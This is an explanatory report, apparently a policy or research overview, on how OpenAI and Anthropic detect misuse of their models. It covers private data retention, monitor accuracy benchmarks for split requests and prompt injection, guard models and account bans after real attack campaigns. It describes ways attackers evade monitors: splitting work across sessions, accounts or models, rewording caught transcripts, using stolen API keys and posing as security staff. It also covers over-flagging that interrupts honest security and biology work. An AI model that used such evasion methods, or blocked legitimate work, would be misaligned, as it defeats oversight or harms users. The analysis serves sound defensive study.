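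#### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system would have the same evidence on the same days, so it could raise an alert just as early. OpenAI would learn that the account might be involved in a cyber attack, but not which servers were on the list. It could therefore suspend the key but couldn't warn the hotel chain. The haulage company could read the full alert, recognise that none of its staff work on hotel systems and pass on the warning.

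#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The alert could come just as early under Anthropic's planned system, but the haulage company would need to read it and cancel the key in time. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief may already have finished.

#### Three ways to make detection harder

If the thief spaced the five sessions two weeks apart, a 30-day record would never contain more than three of them. Longer storage would help, but it would also put more private data at risk.

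The thief could also use keys from five companies. Anthropic could compare sessions across accounts when it holds the records itself. If each company stores its own conversations under its own encryption keys, someone has to combine evidence from the separate stores. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the threats it wants to detect, but its announcement doesn't explain how it would detect it across separate customers. Comparing alert labels would not be enough if the early sessions produced no alerts.

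Incomplete storage creates another gap. OpenAI says that, for some customers whose data it stores, it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A system that kept a random one in ten unflagged sessions would retain all four of an attack's harmless-looking sessions only once in 10,000 attacks. OpenAI doesn't give its actual sampling rate in these rules.

### What customers can get in December 2026

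OpenAI's data rules now list Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who have zero data retention and set up their own storage. The rules also let OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from specific customers on particular models after notifying them in writing.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure for automated checks, and staff may not review it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Because OpenAI gives advance notice, honest customers know when their terms change, but dishonest customers also learn that they should be careful.

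| Arrangement | Who it applies to | Where the content is | When the developer's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: zero data retention | Approved API customers | Not stored after processing, with small exceptions | Images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Approved customers with suitable storage | Customer's infrastructure | The same images, and anything the customer shares |
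| OpenAI: Private Retention | Customers OpenAI notifies, on particular models | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The same images, and when the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | Customers OpenAI notifies in cases of severe risk | OpenAI keeps flagged content | When classifiers flag a possible violation |
| Anthropic: 30-day storage | Default for Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Through a controlled process, for example after a flag |
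| Anthropic: temporary zero data retention | Eligible customers, on Fable models only | Not stored after processing | No stored conversations to read |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customers admitted in phases | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Not required if the customer chooses fully automated review |

Anthropic originally aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the autumn. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models released in November, still describes a phased rollout. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

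The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that storage is essential. The companies that qualify for it are also attractive targets for people who steal API keys, and for now Anthropic checks their conversations without a stored record to compare them with. Anthropic may have judged the risk acceptable for a few months, or found that too many important customers would otherwise leave.

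OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, a way to protect data while the model is processing it. The trial began on 25 November with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and responses stay encrypted and that the model runs on isolated hardware using confidential computing. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) describes it as one of two parts of OpenAI's privacy offer for businesses, alongside zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI has not announced a price or a general release date.

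None of these options is available to people with ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions. They can't move their conversations to their own storage or keep the encryption keys.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have published very little evidence on how well the systems protect privacy or detect misuse. Neither of the two companies had published an independent audit when DeepLearning.AI compared their plans, soon after the plans became public. OpenAI's data rules now refer to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. Outside experts can check a white paper for flaws in the design, but they would need to inspect the running system to confirm that it follows the design.

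Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of Private Safety Processing, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic worked on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Its announcement quotes several customers praising the design, mostly for the control it gives them over their data. Their comments are good evidence that the design meets business requirements, but they don't show how many attacks it would catch.

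The claim with the best outside support may be that a developer can't hand over data it doesn't have. The order in the *New York Times* case was a rough test of this, although the statement that zero-retention customers were unaffected comes from OpenAI itself. It is less clear what a court could do about records in a customer's own storage. According to DeepLearning.AI, neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI developer could obtain them.

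Customers could test detection by staging a harmless version of a split attack from their own accounts and checking whether it triggers an alert. With the developer's agreement, several customers could run the same test to find out whether the system links sessions across companies. No customer appears to have published such a test.

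## Can monitors tell harmful agent work from legitimate work?

Suppose a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second, more careful check that keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones leaves 81 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones. Investigators can read these roughly 181 sessions in a day, and nearly half are harmful. But the system now misses 19 harmful sessions instead of 10.

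Researchers call the share of alerts that are correct the precision. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When misuse is this rare, lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising recall. Raising the first monitor's recall from 90% to 100% would add 10 true alerts a day, while halving its false positive rate would remove 5,000 false alerts a day.

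The 1% is the shakiest of these invented numbers. The harmless sessions that a good first monitor still flags are probably the ones that most resemble attacks, such as authorised security tests. A second monitor can easily dismiss an alert about a history essay that mentions explosives, but it may repeat the first monitor's mistake on a security test if it reads the same transcript. If it dismissed only 80% of the false alerts, 2,000 would remain, and about one alert in 26 would be correct.

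*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect for a related problem, agents hijacked by prompt injection. One of the paper's detectors caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be true if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

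Long agent runs make false alarms more likely, because a monitor that checks every action has more chances to be wrong. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the formula: if each of n tool calls independently has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one in the session is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 15 calls, about the average in one of its tests, and a p of 1%, 14% of harmless sessions would raise an alarm. To keep the rate at 0.1% per session, the monitor could wrongly flag only one call in 15,000, or one in 500,000 if the run had 500 calls. The true requirement is less strict because real errors aren't independent, and a monitor that wrongly flags step 10 will probably flag step 11 too. Still, the higher risk of false alarms may be one reason OpenAI mentions long agent runs among the legitimate work that its checks on Astra might interrupt.

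### A benchmark for misused agents

Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors. A little over half concern split requests. To make these, the researchers took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones that an earlier project had divided into steps, and had Google's Gemma 4 play the agent and make up what its tools returned. They also made versions with unrelated harmless requests between the harmful steps, and versions in which the agent refuses partway through.

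The remaining transcripts concern prompt injection. They start from recorded agent runs in which a tool result contained a malicious instruction. Gemma wrote the endings, in which the agent either obeyed the instruction or ignored it.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most were ordinary language models that read the transcript as it grew and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. Some assessed whether the tasks in the conversation together suggested a harmful purpose, while others assessed whether the agent's latest action was harmful.

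#### How well the monitors ranked transcripts

The main measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful transcript above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

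When Gemma monitored whole conversations, judging actions gave an AUC of 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on injections. Judging content gave 0.96 on split requests but only 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing, because every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction. A monitor that judges content finds that instruction whether the agent follows it or ignores it.

On split requests, where the user intends the harm, judging content worked about as well as judging actions. Its collapse on injections matters for misuse mainly because a content monitor could flag an innocent customer whose agent read a malicious web page but did nothing wrong.

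#### When the first alert came

AUC ignores timing, so a monitor can score well even if it raises the alarm only after the data has been sent. Network security teams have long measured how quickly they detect intrusions, and *StepShield* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that exceed their instructions. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the phishing case, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls inside the window.

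The results below are for Gemma as the monitor, with a false positive rate of at most 10%. The last two columns each use the threshold that gives the best result.

| What the monitor does | AUC, split requests | AUC, injections | Split requests flagged | Split requests first flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the latest message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% |
| Judges the content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% |
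| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores them | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all the badly timed alerts on split requests came too early. Among the monitors for which the researchers separated early from late alerts, late ones occurred in at most 3% of harmful transcripts. The content monitor's alerts often counted as early only because it flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Treating those alerts as if they came at the agent's next message raised the monitor's rate of well-timed alerts from 17% to 41%.

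The researchers also examined 21 alerts that came earlier still. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or searching for a target's login details. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably wrong, and only one was clearly a mistake.

An early alert on a phishing draft would help a developer decide which accounts to watch. It is a weaker reason to stop the agent, because a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing might ask for the same draft. But if the developer waits for stronger evidence, the agent may send the email first.

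On most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed. But a developer looking for misuse may want to investigate a user who asked for help with phishing, even if the agent refused. The alert is a mistake if it interrupts a conversation in which the agent was about to refuse anyway, but it is less clearly a mistake if it only adds a note to the user's account.

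#### What the benchmark cannot measure

One model generated all the agents' messages and all the new tool results. It had access to the attacker's goal, so its text may contain clues that real sessions lack. Language models also labeled where the harm began in the split requests. When a second model labeled 40 transcripts, the two models marked exactly the same message 67.5% of the time.

The timing results depend partly on how the researchers set the threshold. The 50% in the table is for the best threshold, which they chose after seeing the results. When they set the threshold in advance using separate harmless transcripts, as a developer would have to, the same monitor's figure was 38%.

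The benchmark differs most seriously from real use in allowing a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would swamp a large service with false alerts. When the researchers tried a limit of 2%, five of the six main results for Gemma had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts had scored at the top of the scale.

The benchmark also could not confirm a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. It tested for false positives on split requests with 525 harmless transcripts, so a single mistake gives a measured rate of 0.19%. A monitor that made no mistakes on the 525 transcripts could still have a true rate of almost 0.6%.

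Real attackers also adapt. In a small trial, the researchers had a model reword transcripts that a monitor had caught, without changing the harmful actions. The reworded transcripts escaped detection in at most 5 of 40 cases. In SLEIGHT-Bench, another study that Pramod and colleagues discuss, the attacking agent could choose its own actions. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed the same 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. That study concerned misaligned agents, but a person directing an agent can choose its actions too.

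### Reading the task as a whole

The split requests came from *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor in that paper reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of a harmful purpose after each one, and stops the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues found that a small, well-prompted model, given worked examples or told to reason step by step, did better than reasoning models that cost far more.

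The scoring was lenient about timing. Any alert at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable counted as a success, so a monitor could get full credit for an alert at the first request.

Pramod and colleagues confirmed that monitors detect split requests better when they read the whole conversation. On all nine models they compared, this raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 over reading only the latest message. Placing unrelated harmless requests between the harmful steps reduced recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points. But when they tried Chen and colleagues' nine prompts on Gemma, the versions with worked examples gave top scores to 10% to 31% of harmless transcripts, too many to meet even the 10% limit. All nine prompts did poorly on injections because these monitors never read the agent's own messages.

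A monitor that rereads a run from the beginning at every step will have read about 125,000 steps by the end of a 500-step run, compared with 500 for a monitor that reads each step once. Asking the monitor to reason at length takes even more compute, and it didn't reliably help. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model, long reasoning made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC for all four types of prompt tested with and without it.

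A monitor of this kind also loses the earlier context when an attacker starts a new session. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to build malware and phishing pages by splitting the work into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. This is only one case, and Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, but the case is consistent with the laboratory finding that context matters.

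### Guard models on agent sessions

Guard models are safety classifiers that companies release for others to use. Many were trained on single prompts and answers, and their results on agent sessions vary widely. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of split requests at the 10% limit, or 89% when the researchers gave it their own list of forbidden behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 69%. Both caught fewer injections, about 50% and 24% respectively, probably because neither model has a category for an agent that obeys somebody other than its user.

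Other tests in 2026 produced much worse results. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that three guard models, including Qwen3Guard and an older Llama Guard, correctly classified between 46% and 58% of whole agent sessions on average. Guessing would get about 50% on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions. In *BraveGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard appears to have caught only about 1% of the unsafe sessions in which agents operated a computer.

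Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the gap between 69% and 1%, but how researchers read the guard's answer may explain more. Pramod and colleagues ignored the guard's verdict and used the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe", setting the threshold to suit their test. A guard that nearly always answers "safe" can still assign a slightly higher probability to "unsafe" in harmful sessions, and a well-chosen threshold detects those sessions. A business that relies on the same guard's verdict may get far less protection.

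### When intent is unclear

Each of these benchmarks includes the correct answers, but in live traffic a developer may be unable to tell whether a session was harmful even after a long investigation.

One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected $2,000 from one company and $5,000 from another through bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report security flaws. According to Anthropic, the attacker had broken into both companies and extorted them. The attacker seems to have looked for flaws in the same targets both to report and to exploit them.

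Anthropic's biological cases are harder still, because the people involved were working scientists and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic acknowledges that such research can lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus a more dangerous weapon. Based on the application, the researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further and banned the accounts.

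Anthropic's classifier allowed a different grant application, for research on orthopoxviruses. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Both projects concerned how a virus evades the immune system, but Anthropic says the classifier allowed the second because its stated aim was to weaken the virus by removing a gene. Anthropic also says that knowing what the gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its effect.

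A rule based on a project's stated aim is easy to apply, but the applicant decides how to describe that aim. Later documents from the chikungunya project, which Claude helped edit, emphasised the functions the modified virus would lose rather than those it would gain.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in such a programme could answer every question about intent truthfully and still contribute to a weapon.

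Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company was confident its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but can't say the same of its current models. For everyone else, Anthropic therefore restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions in Fable 5 and other recent models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that companies are making such value judgments for society without democratic oversight.

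Cases like these also make the false positive rate harder to interpret. If the rule forbids a kind of research whatever its purpose, blocking a vaccine scientist who does that research counts as correct. A classifier could have almost no false positives when measured against its own rules and still block much legitimate science.

### The cost to honest users

OpenAI says little about how often its checks stop legitimate work. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that they may flag legitimate security research and temporarily limit access during a review, but OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic. If that portion were 0.1%, it would be 10,000 sessions a day on the invented service with 10 million daily sessions.

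An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. Suppose security work makes up 1% of harmless sessions but accounts for half of the false alarms. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate for security work is 5%. A tester who runs 20 sessions a day would be interrupted about once a day, while most other customers would hardly notice the checks.

Published refusal rates suggest that such differences are real. The rate was 0.05% of ordinary traffic for Anthropic's improved weapons classifiers and 4.7% of harmless biology requests for Astra. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies, safeguards and definitions of an error all differ, but the second is much more informative for a biologist.

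An interruption can do more damage to an agent's work than to a chat. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, while someone refused in a chat can rephrase the question. Delays also harm defenders during an attack. A hospital technician trying to understand ransomware spreading through the network may ask about the same code as the attacker, and may not be able to wait for a review.

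Mistakes can also affect ordinary programming. A blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), describes complaints from users of OpenAI's Codex between May and July. Security professionals, system administrators and game designers reported interrupted sessions and flagged accounts. According to the post, an update on 9 July caused Codex to treat routinely sending code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The post is a personal account and doesn't show how many people were affected, but it is a plausible example of a monitor that detects an action without determining whether the user has permission.

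OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* directs people who do potentially high-risk security work to trusted access, which OpenAI aims for very few users to need. That may suit a professional tester, but a game designer has little reason to think they will need trusted access before their work is first interrupted.

### From laboratory accuracy to live traffic

A detector that scores well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one set of agent sessions and tested them on a second. All of them did about as well as guessing on the second set, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, which looked only at the words in each session, had scored 0.999 on the first set. It had learned quirks of the training data, such as the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 5% of the attacks.

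Unfamiliar tools also led to more false positives. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools that had appeared in one detector's training data, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. This matters in practice because customers regularly connect new tools to their agents.

Monitors that follow written instructions seem to transfer better. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, which uses a language model to check whether an agent's action serves a goal the user didn't set. It wasn't trained on either set and scored 0.93 on the second. This is encouraging for the monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, most of which also work from instructions. But if 2% of sessions contained attacks, only about 10% of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be correct running on an open-weight Llama model, and 32% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Like OpenAI's misalignment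 monitor, it would be of little use against fraudsters.

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than live traffic does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. Some tests also use harder cases than typical live traffic. OpenAI built Astra's main safety tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

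The laboratory results are good evidence that monitors can rank sessions, putting most harmful ones above most harmless ones. That is enough to decide which sessions a stronger check should examine. The evidence that monitors can stop agents automatically without interrupting many honest users is much weaker, especially in security and biology. Four figures from live services would help to settle it:

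- **The share of alerts that reviewers confirm, for each type of harm.** If investigators confirm half of the fraud alerts but one in a thousand of the security alerts, automatic blocking may be reasonable for fraud while security work needs verified access. Developers should count the cases that reviewers couldn't decide separately, because forcing them into "harmful" or "harmless" would hide the dual-use problem.
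- **The share of legitimate sessions that checks stop, for each type of work.** Separate rates for security testers, biologists and ordinary programmers would show who bears the cost. Successful appeals are a poor substitute, since many people will simply give up or switch to another company's model.
- **Recall on staged attacks.** A random sample of 10,000 sessions from the invented service would contain, on average, a tenth of one harmful session, so random checks would find almost nothing. Testers could instead run harmless imitations of attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many the monitors catch.
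- **The time from the first harmful action to the stop.** Developers could report how often they stopped an agent before it sent the data or the payment, and how often afterwards. A monitor that usually acts afterwards can still support investigations, but it doesn't protect the first victim.

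## Does banning an account stop the operation?

Banning an account stops its user from reaching the developer's model through that account. It doesn't log attackers out of networks they have already entered, recover stolen data or remove malware from a victim's computers. A ban stops more of an operation when the attackers still need a model for much of their work and can't easily get another account or use a different model.

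The most detailed public cases come from Anthropic, which can describe only the part of each operation that involved Claude.

### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. In one month the campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

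At that pace, the criminal reached a new organisation about every two days, so a ban one week earlier might have spared four of them. Anthropic appears to have found the campaign through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an alert. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of attack. But the criminal still had the stolen data and could keep demanding money for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

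Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company disclosed in November 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms. Agents then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, an agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

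Claude's output also exaggerated findings and sometimes included false ones, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check it. Anthropic's systems detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Evidence suggests the group also gave other teams its access to victims' networks for longer-term spying. Those teams may not have needed Claude, in which case Anthropic's warnings to the victims mattered more than its bans.

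### Four operations from the September 2026 report

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents set up phishing campaigns, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rewrote it until it went undetected.

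A ban should hurt GTG-20006 more than most attackers, because repeatedly rewriting malware takes a capable model. But the group had registered its own devices in victims' systems and set up scheduled jobs that renewed stolen logins and copied files without human involvement. If those jobs are ordinary scripts, they could keep running without Claude.

Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes a day can't prevent a breach that fast, though it may protect the next victim. In another attack, the affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and agents did nearly all the work. They also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.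 They created new logins for themselves so they would still have access after a victim changed the old ones. Anthropic says it banned their accounts and worked with victims and the authorities to limit the damage.

GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, and took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched network and security products around the clock for unknown flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group added working exploits to a private collection, which it would still have after a ban. It also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that agents could resume work in a new session. Another company's model could probably use the same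 notes.

The fourth attacker was a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) working alone in the spring of 2026. They targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and got into at least 14. The stolen data included party members' and donors' records and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist combined it with data from older breaches to build a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. They also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the attack back.

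Anthropic says it disrupted all six of these operations, but it doesn't say what the attackers did next in any of them. It explains how it detected the operation only in the two cases from 2025. It also gives few start dates, so it is hard to tell how long most of the attackers had been using Claude. Some had used it for a long time. Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure and appears to have compromised major telecoms companies.

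### Attacks using OpenAI's and Google's models

Cases involving other developers' models raise the same problem. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe an attack on the Mexican government and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude Code. If either company had closed the attackers' accounts, they would still have had the other's model.

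In 2025, Google found malware called PROMPTFLUX that, while running, sends Gemini a request every hour to rewrite the malware's code. Malware like this still depends on the AI developer after the attacker releases it. If Google cuts off its access to Gemini, the malware can no longer rewrite itself this way, but the copies already on victims' computers remain.

### Attackers who use a customer's key

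The hacktivist carried out attacks for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist had written a program to find keys that companies had accidentally exposed, and switched between these keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' own. If a company normally sends 50,000 requests a day, an attacker who adds 500 increases its traffic by only 1%.

A stolen key hides the attacker, provides free computing and can be sold. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their victim's key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue attacking a non-profit organisation. Another extortionist, GTG-50020, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then switched to those keys for its attacks. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure. According to Anthropic, it was trying to access an unreleased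 Claude model and failed.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the developer can't simply ban the account, because it belongs to the victim. Cancelling the key stops the attacker but may also take down the victim's own products until they install a new one. The new key may be stolen too. Anthropic describes criminals who set up fake AI services offering cheap access to leading models and infected the computers of people who used them with malware. If a victim replaced a stolen login, the malware sent the criminals the new one. Only the victim can fix this, by removing the malware.

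Resellers can also separate the account holder from the attacker. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. If a developer traces an attack to one of those logins, the account holder could be a victim of theft, and the attacker could have bought access from a reseller without ever dealing with the owner or the thief.

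### What happened after bans

The results that developers have reported after bans are mixed. The clearest example of an operator returning involves the platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, including for the chikungunya project. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the platform's traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention.

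The platform's operator also adapted to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. A test run before each release failed if forbidden questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Other operators have behaved similarly. Alibaba moved its copying to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to mass-produce fake political news, and Anthropic says it expects this person to try again. In Kenya, Anthropic found someone generating political tweets in batches of 50 after OpenAI passed on a tip about "recidivist activity" on its own platform. The wording suggests that someone had returned after an OpenAI ban, and that the ban had not ended the wider activity. The Kenyan campaign seems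 to have reached no real audience.

A ban can also come after the attacker has finished the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the ban didn't affect the platform because it runs on the customer's own computers with local models.

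A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic says that "disrupted" in its weapons cases means it banned every account it could link to the actor, and so shut down the whole operation. But it also has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. The ban may therefore have ended the group's use of Claude without ending its weapons programme.

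Even a ban before the first request may not stop a campaign. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks caught two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just opened, and the hackers abandoned the other two without using them. Claude gave them no help, but their wider campaign, which uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers, went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

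### What bans do achieve

Developers argue that banning an account is useful even if the criminal group behind it keeps operating, because the ban raises attackers' costs, produces information that improves detection and gives victims a chance to respond.

An early ban can prevent harm. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its later stages had targeted real people. Developers may also see influence campaigns while operators are still planning them and writing posts. Most of the influence content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement, and Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they had an audience. It is less clear how much difference the bans made, because many influence campaigns fail anyway.

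Investigations also help catch later attackers, as the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues did. After the North Korean cases, Anthropic improved its tools for matching activity on its service with technical clues from other companies. The biology platform's return was also somewhat useful, because investigators learned more about how the platform worked.

A warning can help victims more than the ban does. A company that knows of an intrusion can disable the attackers' logins, remove their devices and check its backups. The developer may know about the intrusion before the victim does, and its records may show which systems the agent entered.

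How much a ban disrupts an operation depends on what the attacker needs the model for. The fake dating apps used Claude for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so losing access would have stopped most conversations at once. But many models can play a flirtatious character, so the studio could probably have found a replacement quickly. GTG-20006 would have more trouble replacing a model that can rewrite malware until security products no longer detect it. The Malian intelligence service doesn't need a replacement for Claude because its platform already works.

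Developers have published too little to show how often bans have a lasting effect. It would help if they reported what share of banned groups investigators saw again within six months, and how long those groups took to return. These figures would still miss groups that came back unnoticed or moved to another developer, but they would be better evidence than a count of banned accounts.

### Moving to another model

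Some attackers already use several models before a ban, as in OpenAI's cases. The hacktivist had agents check findings from several models. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also connected the software to a model on an internal network.

Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards were degrading the results. Zhipu's employees then continued the copying with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought these had weaker protection.

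Splitting a task between models can also get around safeguards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by Jones and colleagues, in which an open-weight Llama model and Claude 3 Opus divided up the work of producing malicious code. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. Both models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. The attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the stronger model and the openly harmful parts to one that won't refuse.

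Open-weight models have also become more capable. In April 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 beat a Claude 4.6 model on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. When attackers run such a model on their own computers, the developer has no account to ban.

If safeguards push someone to a weaker model, their work may still be slower and less likely to succeed. In one campaign that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, the attackers used DeepSeek to gather information about targets but relied on Claude for the harder work of assessing flaws and running attack tools. A researcher working on bird flu, whose requests Anthropic's newer models would have blocked, used the much weaker Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help. The effect of switching shrinks as the alternative models improve.

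### Detecting agents from the target's side

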